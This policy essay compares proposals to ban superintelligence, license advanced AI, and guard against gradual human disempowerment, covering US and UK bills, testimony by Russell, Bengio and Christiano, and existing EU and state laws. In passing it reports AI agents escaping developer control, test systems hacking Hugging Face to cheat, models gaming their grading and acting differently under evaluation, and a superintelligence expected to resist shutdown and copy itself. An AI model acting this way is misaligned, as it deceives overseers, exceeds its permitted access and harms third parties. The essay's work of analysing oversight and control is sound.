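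The case for a ban does not require Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. MIRI notes in its draft treaty that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and asks how governments should respond even at those odds. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 800 million deaths. Roughly 62 million people die each year, so even a superintelligence that abolished death would have to arrive about thirteen years sooner to save as many. This rough calculation supports a delay of several years if the delay removes the risk. It supports an open-ended ban much less, unless one also counts future generations. It also counts only deaths, not disempowerment.

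### What Aguirre would forbid, and by what means

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the successor to *Close the Gates*, Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely capable, but each does only one job. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are strong in all three respects, because they can replace people rather than assist them. He proposes four measures to stop development short of that combination, and well short of superintelligence, while companies continue to build what he calls tools.

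1. Compute accounting. Developers would use a standard method to work out how many operations went into training a model and how many it performs per second in use, and report both figures. Without an agreed count, no authority could apply a limit.
2. Compute caps. The law would forbid training a model with more than 10^27 operations, or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second. The first cap limits how capable a model can become, and the second limits how fast it can think. Chips could help with enforcement if they worked only with a regularly renewed permission.
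3. Strict liability. Someone harmed by a system strong in all three respects would not have to prove that its developer was careless, and could recover the full sum from any company responsible. Executives could be personally liable. Narrower, weaker or more passive systems would escape these rules, so companies would have a financial reason to build them.
4. Tiered safety rules. A system weak in all three respects would face no requirements. One that was strong in two would need registration before training, then independent audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. One that was strong in all three would need official approval before training even began, and much stronger guarantees before release, including an off switch that nobody could remove. Anything above the caps would be illegal until countries agreed to raise them.

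The prohibition consists of the caps on the computation used to train and run a model. The best AI chips of 2024 each performed roughly 10^15 operations per second. A hundred thousand of them running at full speed would reach the cap on running a model, and after about four months (10^7 seconds) they would reach the cap on training. The largest training runs of early 2025 were already within a factor of ten of the training cap.

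Liability can help only by making insurers and boards of directors nervous beforehand, because no court could award damages after humanity had lost control. Fixed caps on compute would allow steadily stronger systems, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this uncertainty by suggesting a far lower limit, under which nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, one four-thousandth of what Aguirre would permit for a single training run.

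### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The preamble listed disempowerment among the reasons for concern, along with extinction and the loss of civil liberties.

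The condition about public support goes beyond safety. Under the statement, superintelligence would stay illegal if most people did not want it, even if every scientist thought it safe. That makes sense if a society can lose something by handing over its decisions even when nobody gets hurt. The condition about scientific consensus is harder to apply, because the statement names no one to judge whether scientists agree, and it is unclear how they could agree about a kind of system that nobody may build.

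The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026 repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds rules for other AI. Powerful systems would need an off switch, and developers would not be allowed to build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown. Other parts concern monopolies, children and the legal responsibility of companies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still support most of the declaration. This widens the coalition but makes it harder to tell how many supporters care about the ban.

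ControlAI argues from national sovereignty. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Epoch Times, in an interview carried by California Insider, that a ban on superintelligence could leave many harmless specialised uses of AI untouched. The group has persuaded more than 125 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wants Britain to put the subject on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

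### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. They rely less on theories about superintelligence than on what AI companies admit. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Sanders had taken the same approach in March, when his summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) began with warnings from Elon Musk and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

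The companies' admissions make a good case for supervising the companies. The admissions support a permanent ban less directly, because a company that loses track of its agents for two weeks and then stops them has not lost control for good. Sanders also has to argue that the same failure with a much stronger system would be irreversible, and he relies on arguments like Aguirre's for that.

The definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that met either would be illegal to develop or deploy. One part concerns how well the system thinks, and the other concerns what it could do to humanity. The wording has varied since the announcement. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, dates from 3 September. Three accounts describe the later text: Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take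 a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026, an Associated Press report), and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Source | Ability to think | Power over humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could with easy changes | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
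| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow human governments |
| Stan, on the later text | Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Fortune, on the later text | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Roll Call, on the later text | Exceeds human cognition across domains | Could destroy humanity |

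The most important difference is the word "match", which appears in the summary of 3 September but in none of the three accounts of the later text. A system that matches humans is human-level AI, which most people distinguish from superintelligence. Sanders and Casar may have removed the word, or reporters may have shortened the text. The press release of 3 September also omitted it, even though the summary from the same day included it. The change from "a broad range" to "most" would also narrow the ban, since a system could match people at many tasks without beating them at most.

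The part about power is unusual because it makes human disempowerment a legal test. If "disempowerment" has its ordinary meaning in this debate, the test covers a system that could take control, even if it would then keep everyone comfortable. But the test does not cover gradual disempowerment, which nobody plans, because it requires that a system be able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment.

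A separate part of the bill pauses work on "advanced" AI. According to Stan, this means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, one hundredth of Aguirre's cap. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that many. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, so a president who disliked the department might prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get final approval before release, so the bill amounts to licensing for advanced AI short of superintelligence.

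The department would also monitor systems for dangerous abilities, have developers remove those abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It is unclear what would happen to a system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign.

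People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill also commits the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced his bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed one. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement.

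ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft of the bill that was introduced, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it has the capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their work. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition in the bill as introduced, and the quoted words differ only in having "capability" for "capabilities". The law firm's outline of the rest also fits the draft, which includes controls on precursors, new criminal offences with large fines or imprisonment, and a duty on ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The details below come from the draft.

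Defining superintelligence by its effects avoids disputes over how to measure intelligence. It also puts the law's purpose into the definition, since ControlAI fears that human authorities will lose the ability to govern. But the list leaves out Parliament, the courts and voters, so a system that made elections meaningless while the army and the police carried on as usual might fall outside the definition.

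The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own. If a hostile government used an obedient AI to cripple the police, that AI could count as a superintelligence, even though people would be in full control of it. An earlier amendment supported by the same campaigners, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, did require autonomy. Its definition is much narrower because a superintelligence must be able to do all three of the following things: "autonomously compromise national security", evade human oversight and destabilise relations between countries.

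Defining superintelligence by its effects is also impractical, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, and the law is useless once a system has done so. The draft therefore regulates what comes before superintelligence.

The Home Secretary would have to list compute as a precursor resource. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their compute, how much and, as far as they know, for what. Every supplier would have to report any suspicion that someone was using its compute to commit an offence.

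The draft names four abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. These abilities count only if the system can use them with little or no real human direction. Developers would have to guard against material improvements in them by taking precautions such as filtering the training data and not rewarding the relevant behaviour.

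**Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or more feasible. The draft names one, the automation of AI research, and prohibits it outright. The prohibition applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. A company might get around this by having someone approve every stage without reading it. Under the section on skills, nominal human involvement does not count, but the section on accelerants has no such wording.

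The draft's penalties for individuals are harsher than the American bill's, but it would fine companies rather than dissolve them. Anyone who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence, or intentionally worked on automating AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. After a conviction for building or running a superintelligence, the court would have to order the model seized and, normally, destroyed. Recklessness would be enough to convict someone of developing a superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. Ignoring the required precautions is a lesser offence that carries a fine, though the draft's penalty clause for it cites the wrong subsection.

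### Would either definition cover a current model?

OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That makes the model a good test of both laws.

Astra would probably be illegal under the wording of 3 September. That wording covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, but the summary does not specify which humans. If the standard is a typical adult, a leading model of 2026 meets it in writing, programming, translation, mathematics and much else. If the standard is the best expert in each field, the answer is less clear, but a prosecutor could quote Brockman. OpenAI could not easily use Astra's remaining weaknesses as a defence, because the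 summary includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach the standard.

Under the later wording, as Stan reports it, Astra would have to beat humans in most domains or tasks. A court would need a list of all cognitive tasks to decide what "most" meant, and would still have to choose whether to compare Astra with the typical adult or with experts. Two judges could reasonably disagree, because Astra might well fail the test against experts and pass it against everyone else.

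The part about power almost certainly does not cover Astra. Leading models have some of the abilities a takeover would require, but there is no evidence that any of them could disempower humanity. The summary of 3 September is slightly less clear because it mentions "undermining" the American government, which a hacking or disinformation campaign could do. But the natural reading is that undermining the government matters only as a way of disempowering humanity.

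The pause would cover Astra however superintelligence is defined, since its training almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations. If Roll Call is right that the bill bans systems with precursor characteristics, Astra could also fall under that ban, because current models can deceive people. Pinsent Masons mentions a recent case in which an AI tool did so to achieve its objective.

Astra would probably not count as a superintelligence in Britain. AI agents from OpenAI and other companies have broken into businesses' computer systems, but that falls far short of seriously damaging national security by defeating the police or the army. A cautious lawyer might still worry that the definition uses "can" without setting a minimum likelihood, and that it uses "circumvent", which ordinary criminals do to the police every day.

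The precursor rules would matter much more to OpenAI. An agent that breaks into computers without human direction already has one of the four listed skills. Having that skill is not an offence, but training a successor that is materially better at hacking could be. The draft would presume a substantial risk that the training would help develop a superintelligence, and a court would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Models that improve at programming usually improve at hacking too, and the draft requires developers to manage gains that carry over in this way. In practice, the British bill could therefore stop most general improvements to leading models long before any of them met its definition of superintelligence.

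It would do so only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. OpenAI could keep training models in America. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, probably could not avoid the law by using American data centres, because the technical and organisational steps taken in Britain also count.

### The complaint about human-level AI

Critics say the American bill covers too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. This is a strong objection to the wording of 3 September. Sanders describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a much higher bar than matching people at a broad range of tasks. Voters who support banning such a mind may not want to ban AI that meets only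 the lower bar.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he speaks enthusiastically about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. This addresses the fear that the law would stop AI altogether, since smaller and more specialised systems would stay legal. It does not explain why the bill's definition should include human-level AI, or how a company could tell whether the definition covered its system. If the word "match" really has been removed, that would be a better reply.

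Some supporters of prohibition would defend the broader wording. Aguirre wants to stop development at human-level systems that are autonomous and general, because anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies of such a system at high speed, and the copies could help build something stronger. On this view, a ban that covered only superintelligence would come too late. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. A law with that definition would allow a system that beat everyone at politics, war and science but remained poor at one minor task. A low threshold would outlaw products that people already use, while a high one might take effect too late. This helps explain why both bills also regulate compute, which inspectors can count before training starts. Sponsors who want the low threshold should argue openly for a ban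 on human-level AI.

### Prospects

Neither bill is likely to become law. Private members' bills in Britain rarely pass without government support. In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, published the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported that ministers would not back it but were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. Sobel seems to expect his bill to fail, but argues that it will at least force the government to confront the threat.

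The Associated Press gave the Sanders and Casar bill "long odds" in a Congress with Republican majorities. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win outright. Some in the industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Sanders wants candidates to take up the issue and says they have "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3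 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

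## The case for licensing and supervising advanced AI

Many people who share the fear behind the two prohibition bills want governments to license advanced AI case by case rather than outlaw a whole class of it. Developers would get permission only if they could show that people will keep control of what they build. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under similar rules. How much these rules would differ from a ban depends on whether anyone can show this for a very capable AI system, and leading advocates of licensing admit that nobody currently can.

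### Russell's testimony of 2023

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who named the gorilla problem, gave the fullest early statement of this position when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In his *Written Testimony*, he asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

Russell thought the usual way of building AI made this difficult. Developers give a system an objective to pursue, and if they state it badly, they get what he called the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A more intelligent system could protect a mistaken objective by gathering resources, deceiving people and blocking their attempts to interfere. Large language models worried Russell more because nobody states their objectives at all. They learn to imitate human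 writing and may pick up the goals behind it, such as getting rich or powerful, without anyone being able to check.

Russell proposed conditions under which companies could go on building AI, because he did not want the world to give up on it. He valued general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion, assuming it could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living.

The first conditions are licences for developers and a register of hardware, AI systems and possibly large training runs. A regulator can't enforce the other conditions if it doesn't know who is building what. Russell denied that this would be a heavy burden. He pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and that about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

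The law would then forbid AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other computers, since a system that does either may escape its developer's control. Russell also listed helping people to make biological weapons and defaming real individuals. A developer whose system did any of these things would have to take it off the market immediately and might also be fined. Russell would not accept the excuse that prevention was too hard. He hoped the threat of losing a product would push companies to research how to make AI predictable.

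Withdrawing a product achieves little if copies keep running. Developers would therefore need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if the system copied itself or broke into another computer. Russell also asked for a new federal agency that could write rules, because AI changes faster than Congress legislates. The EU had already needed to add a section on language models to its draft AI Act because the drafters had not foreseen them.

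An incident in 2026 exposed a gap in this scheme. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in The House by the MP Alex Sobel, says that OpenAI was testing some of its systems when they escaped the test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal information that would help them cheat. Russell's shutdown duty would have covered this, but his withdrawal rule might not have, because a company cannot withdraw a system from the market before releasing it.

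Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. A system could avoid all the forbidden behaviours and still be dangerous. He therefore placed the burden of proof on developers. He argued that makers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

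He added that, according to food safety experts, there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. The comparison with other industries is still popular. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the "so-called godfathers of AI" made it in the Financial Times in October 2026, citing medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, though the White House showed little interest. But inspectors know what makes a sandwich dangerous, and engineers have standard designs for a safe reactor. Russell conceded that AI had nothing equivalent, and compared the existing methods of making language models safe to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". The comparison with other industries is a good argument about who should have to prove that AI is safe, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could.

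### Bengio's licences and countermeasures

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, testified at the same hearing. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says four things determine how much harm an AI system can do: who has access to it, how well its aims match human ones, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect the world. A government could act on any of them. For example, a weakly aligned system might be tolerable if it could only answer questions from a few vetted researchers, but much less so if it could spend money online.

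Bengio wanted licences that came with standard duties to assess and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. Unlike Russell, he also planned for the possibility that the rules would fail, because "no regulation is going to be perfect". He asked for research into defending society against rogue AI, to be done in several highly secure laboratories overseen by more than one country.

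Bengio foresaw a failure involving open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Adapting such a model to a harmful purpose costs very little, though training it may cost a hundred million dollars. Bengio had no complete solution, but suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large models in this way. A licensing authority would have to make that decision before a model is released, because it can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies from thousands of private computers.

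Bengio has since moved closer to the prohibitionists. In 2025 he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* and founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals, and that might check the actions of systems that do. These views are compatible with licensing, since they amount to refusing permission for one kind of AI while looking for another kind that could qualify.

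### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026, Paul Christiano began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, led safety work at OpenAI and then at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Even an American president would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen would have of stopping the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die. But he added that even if nobody did, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", so he defines it by disempowerment rather than extinction.

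He gave further figures in an interview published the following week by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. They cover different events, periods and conditions:

| Event | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
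| Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | About one in three |

People who repeat the figures often drop the conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead, but leaves out the three years. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, AI will "probably kill most of us". But Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely of many causes can have a probability well under one half.

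The figures are at least roughly consistent. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Multiplying a one-third chance of superintelligence by a one-half chance of losing control of it gives about 17%, which fits "significantly more" than 10%. (This is only a rough check, since developers could combine several approaches, and a system might slip out of control without taking over within the year.)

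Nobody has measured either of those chances, however, and the forecast is one well-placed expert's judgement. Christiano bases it mainly on AI doing more and more of the work of AI research, which could speed up progress sharply, and on hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. These results are strong evidence of ability but weak evidence about whether a system would want control. On that point he relies on a claim about training, summarised by Field, that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

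### A pause until developers can stop thieves

Christiano's main proposal is unusual because it focuses on theft. He expects that developers will eventually see warning signs and want to slow down. Slowing down would be dangerous if a rival could steal the most advanced models, or the methods for making them, and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. So he wants both companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the results. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*: "I think they should stop that right now." He thought that fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

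In Toronto he described the pause more broadly, as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", but his reasoning was the same. In one of the later lectures, covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He wanted developers to slow down now so that they would still be able to slow down later.

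This proposal has an advantage over most versions of licensing, because a government can test whether it has worked. It could hire skilled hackers to attack a company's systems and keep the pause in place until the hackers failed. Nobody knows how to run an equally convincing test of an AI's goals. But developers would still have to use the time that good security gave them to make a system safe, because they could lose control of it even if nobody could steal it.

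Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view. He thought the pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he also described the attitude that prevents such agreements, that if one company holds back, another will go ahead. A licensing authority could help by requiring the same security from every developer in its country.

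Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports slowing AI development but not stopping it. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, he called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was not possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations, and would resume development slowly if China clearly refused. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. A national slowdown could work if that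 takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

*Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build their ability to regulate instead of restricting AI now. Strict rules may drive developers to countries with less oversight, and the precautionary principle doesn't tell officials what to restrict, since it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Christiano also wants to keep options open, but he thinks it may be too late to only prepare.

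### The British "kill switch"

Campaigners in Britain have asked for a last-resort power to shut AI down. Sobel, the sponsor of the British prohibition bill, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres in the United Kingdom to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI counts more than ten MPs from several parties among its supporters, and in September 2026 members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers of this kind, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Sobel considers this power insufficient and also wants a ban, because he expects a superintelligence to resist shutdown and copy itself.

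The government rejected the kill switch that month. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. This is a fair objection when the system runs abroad, but a poor one when an agent is attacking British hospitals from a British data centre.

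Timing may be a bigger problem for the switch. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion until ordinary people couldn't tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. A minister would have to order the shutdown before the system could do this, probably on incomplete evidence, and the order would also cut off everyone else who depended on the data centre.

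Ministers soon moved towards supervision instead. On 12 October the minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament that Britain could not rely on AI companies alone to judge their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government was considering how the cyber bill could cover "loss of control risks", for instance through near-miss reporting, and was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later it tabled an amendment, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

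Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the British government's new clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The powers would reach foreign developers through their customers. For example, the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models. Companies already delay or withhold 7% of their model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This is a real but modest drawback, and supporters of supervision would have to show that the benefits of the rules outweigh it.

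In November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legal framework for the safety of the most capable AI. The government's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but only because companies let it, and nobody has to act if its findings differ from theirs. The report lists ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, compulsory incident reports, evidence of safety before release, and a power to halt deployment. Much of this resembles Russell's list of three years earlier. The committee also asks for controls on how companies train and use models internally, which would help with cases like the attack on Hugging Face, and for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release.

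### Laws that already name loss of control

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on the most capable models, and they describe loss of control differently.

The EU's code of practice of July 2025 describes loss of control most broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers who sign the code must decide beforehand how much risk they would accept, assess each model, and go ahead only if the risk is within that limit. They make this judgement themselves but must report it to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act that it explains are binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and to restrict or recall a model. The power of recall is very close to the removal from the market that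 Russell proposes.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. One kind of reportable incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". This wording excludes an agent that escapes and hacks another company but injures nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state may therefore hear about the most serious failures but miss many milder ones that would have given warning.

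New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of increased danger, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban on such releases, brought the wording close to California's and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

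None of the three laws requires a developer to get official approval before release, so they provide supervision but not licensing. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who led the 2023 hearing, would go further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for anyone who released a system without complying. Developers would have to take part before release, but the bill doesn't set a standard that a system must meet. The department would use what it learned to advise Congress on permanent rules.

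A draft federal bill would bar states from regulating how companies develop models. It would threaten both state laws, which mainly impose duties on developers. Advocates of licensing need not object to a single national standard, and Russell himself asked for a federal agency. But if Congress removed the state rules without creating its own regulator, American developers would face less supervision than they do now.

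### If nobody can pass the test

Prohibitionists object that licensing depends on a safety test that does not exist. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain why MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. If MIRI is right, no honest inspector could approve such a system, and approval would only make it look safe.

Supporters of testing concede much of this. Amodei told the senators in 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before release, but also that the science of testing was "in its infancy". He said it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and that releasing it creates the risk. Christiano adds that when models notice they are being tested, they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

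Supporters of licensing can answer that the authority may refuse permission. Under Russell's rule, a developer who cannot demonstrate safety gets no permission, whether the system is dangerous or the science is too weak to tell. A strict authority would approve nothing close to superintelligence until the science improved, so the result would be much the same as a ban. Most prohibitionists would also need the test they say is missing, because they would have to know when to lift their ban.

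The remaining disagreement between the two camps is about how officials behave when the evidence is unclear. A ban stays in place until a legislature publicly changes the law, whereas a licensing authority has to keep refusing some of the richest companies in the world, which may already have spent billions on the system in question. Prohibitionists have good reason to doubt that it would keep refusing. Refusing would be easier if developers had to apply before training, when they had less to lose. Licensing also attracts the opposite complaint, that it gives too much power to the officials and companies who control the licences.

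A ban on superintelligence alone would not cover weaker systems, including those that have already escaped from tests. Both prohibition bills also contain rules for AI below the superintelligence threshold, so their sponsors seem to accept this.

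## The case for protecting human roles from gradual replacement

Bans and licences bind the companies that build AI, but they would do much less to prevent people from losing influence because employers, ministries and audiences each chose AI as cheaper or better than a person. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through such gradual disempowerment, without any AI system rebelling. The idea reached mainstream American news in October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

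### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. People do it deliberately when they vote or take their business elsewhere. They also do it without intending to, because institutions depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a broadcaster needs writers and an audience. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has to keep most of it fed, fairly healthy and not too angry. AI that can do people's work removes this dependence. It may also weaken deliberate control, since an election matters only if those who run the state act on the result.

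Supporters of the argument think democracy spread partly because states needed ordinary people as workers and soldiers. For most of history, ordinary people had almost no say in government. They gained one around the time of the Industrial Revolution, when countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies. If this explanation is right, democracy could retreat once AI replaces people in the economy and the military.

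Pensioners are hard to explain under this theory. They neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them. This may be because pensioners vote, and because the workers around them expect to be pensioners one day. If so, votes and sympathy can protect people whom the economy does not need, at least while most other people are still needed.

### The economy, culture and the state

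In the economy, the process begins with ordinary cost-cutting. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that keeps them, so even an employer who prefers human staff may have to replace them or close. Wages then fall as a share of national income, and workers control a smaller share of spending. People might still get richer in absolute terms while their share shrank. In the worse case, they could no longer afford what they need, much as horses were no longer worth feeding once tractors did their work.

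*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, describes an intermediate stage in the replacement of human workers. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams outcompete others because they are more efficient, but their output drifts away from what their human members value, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still have the jobs.

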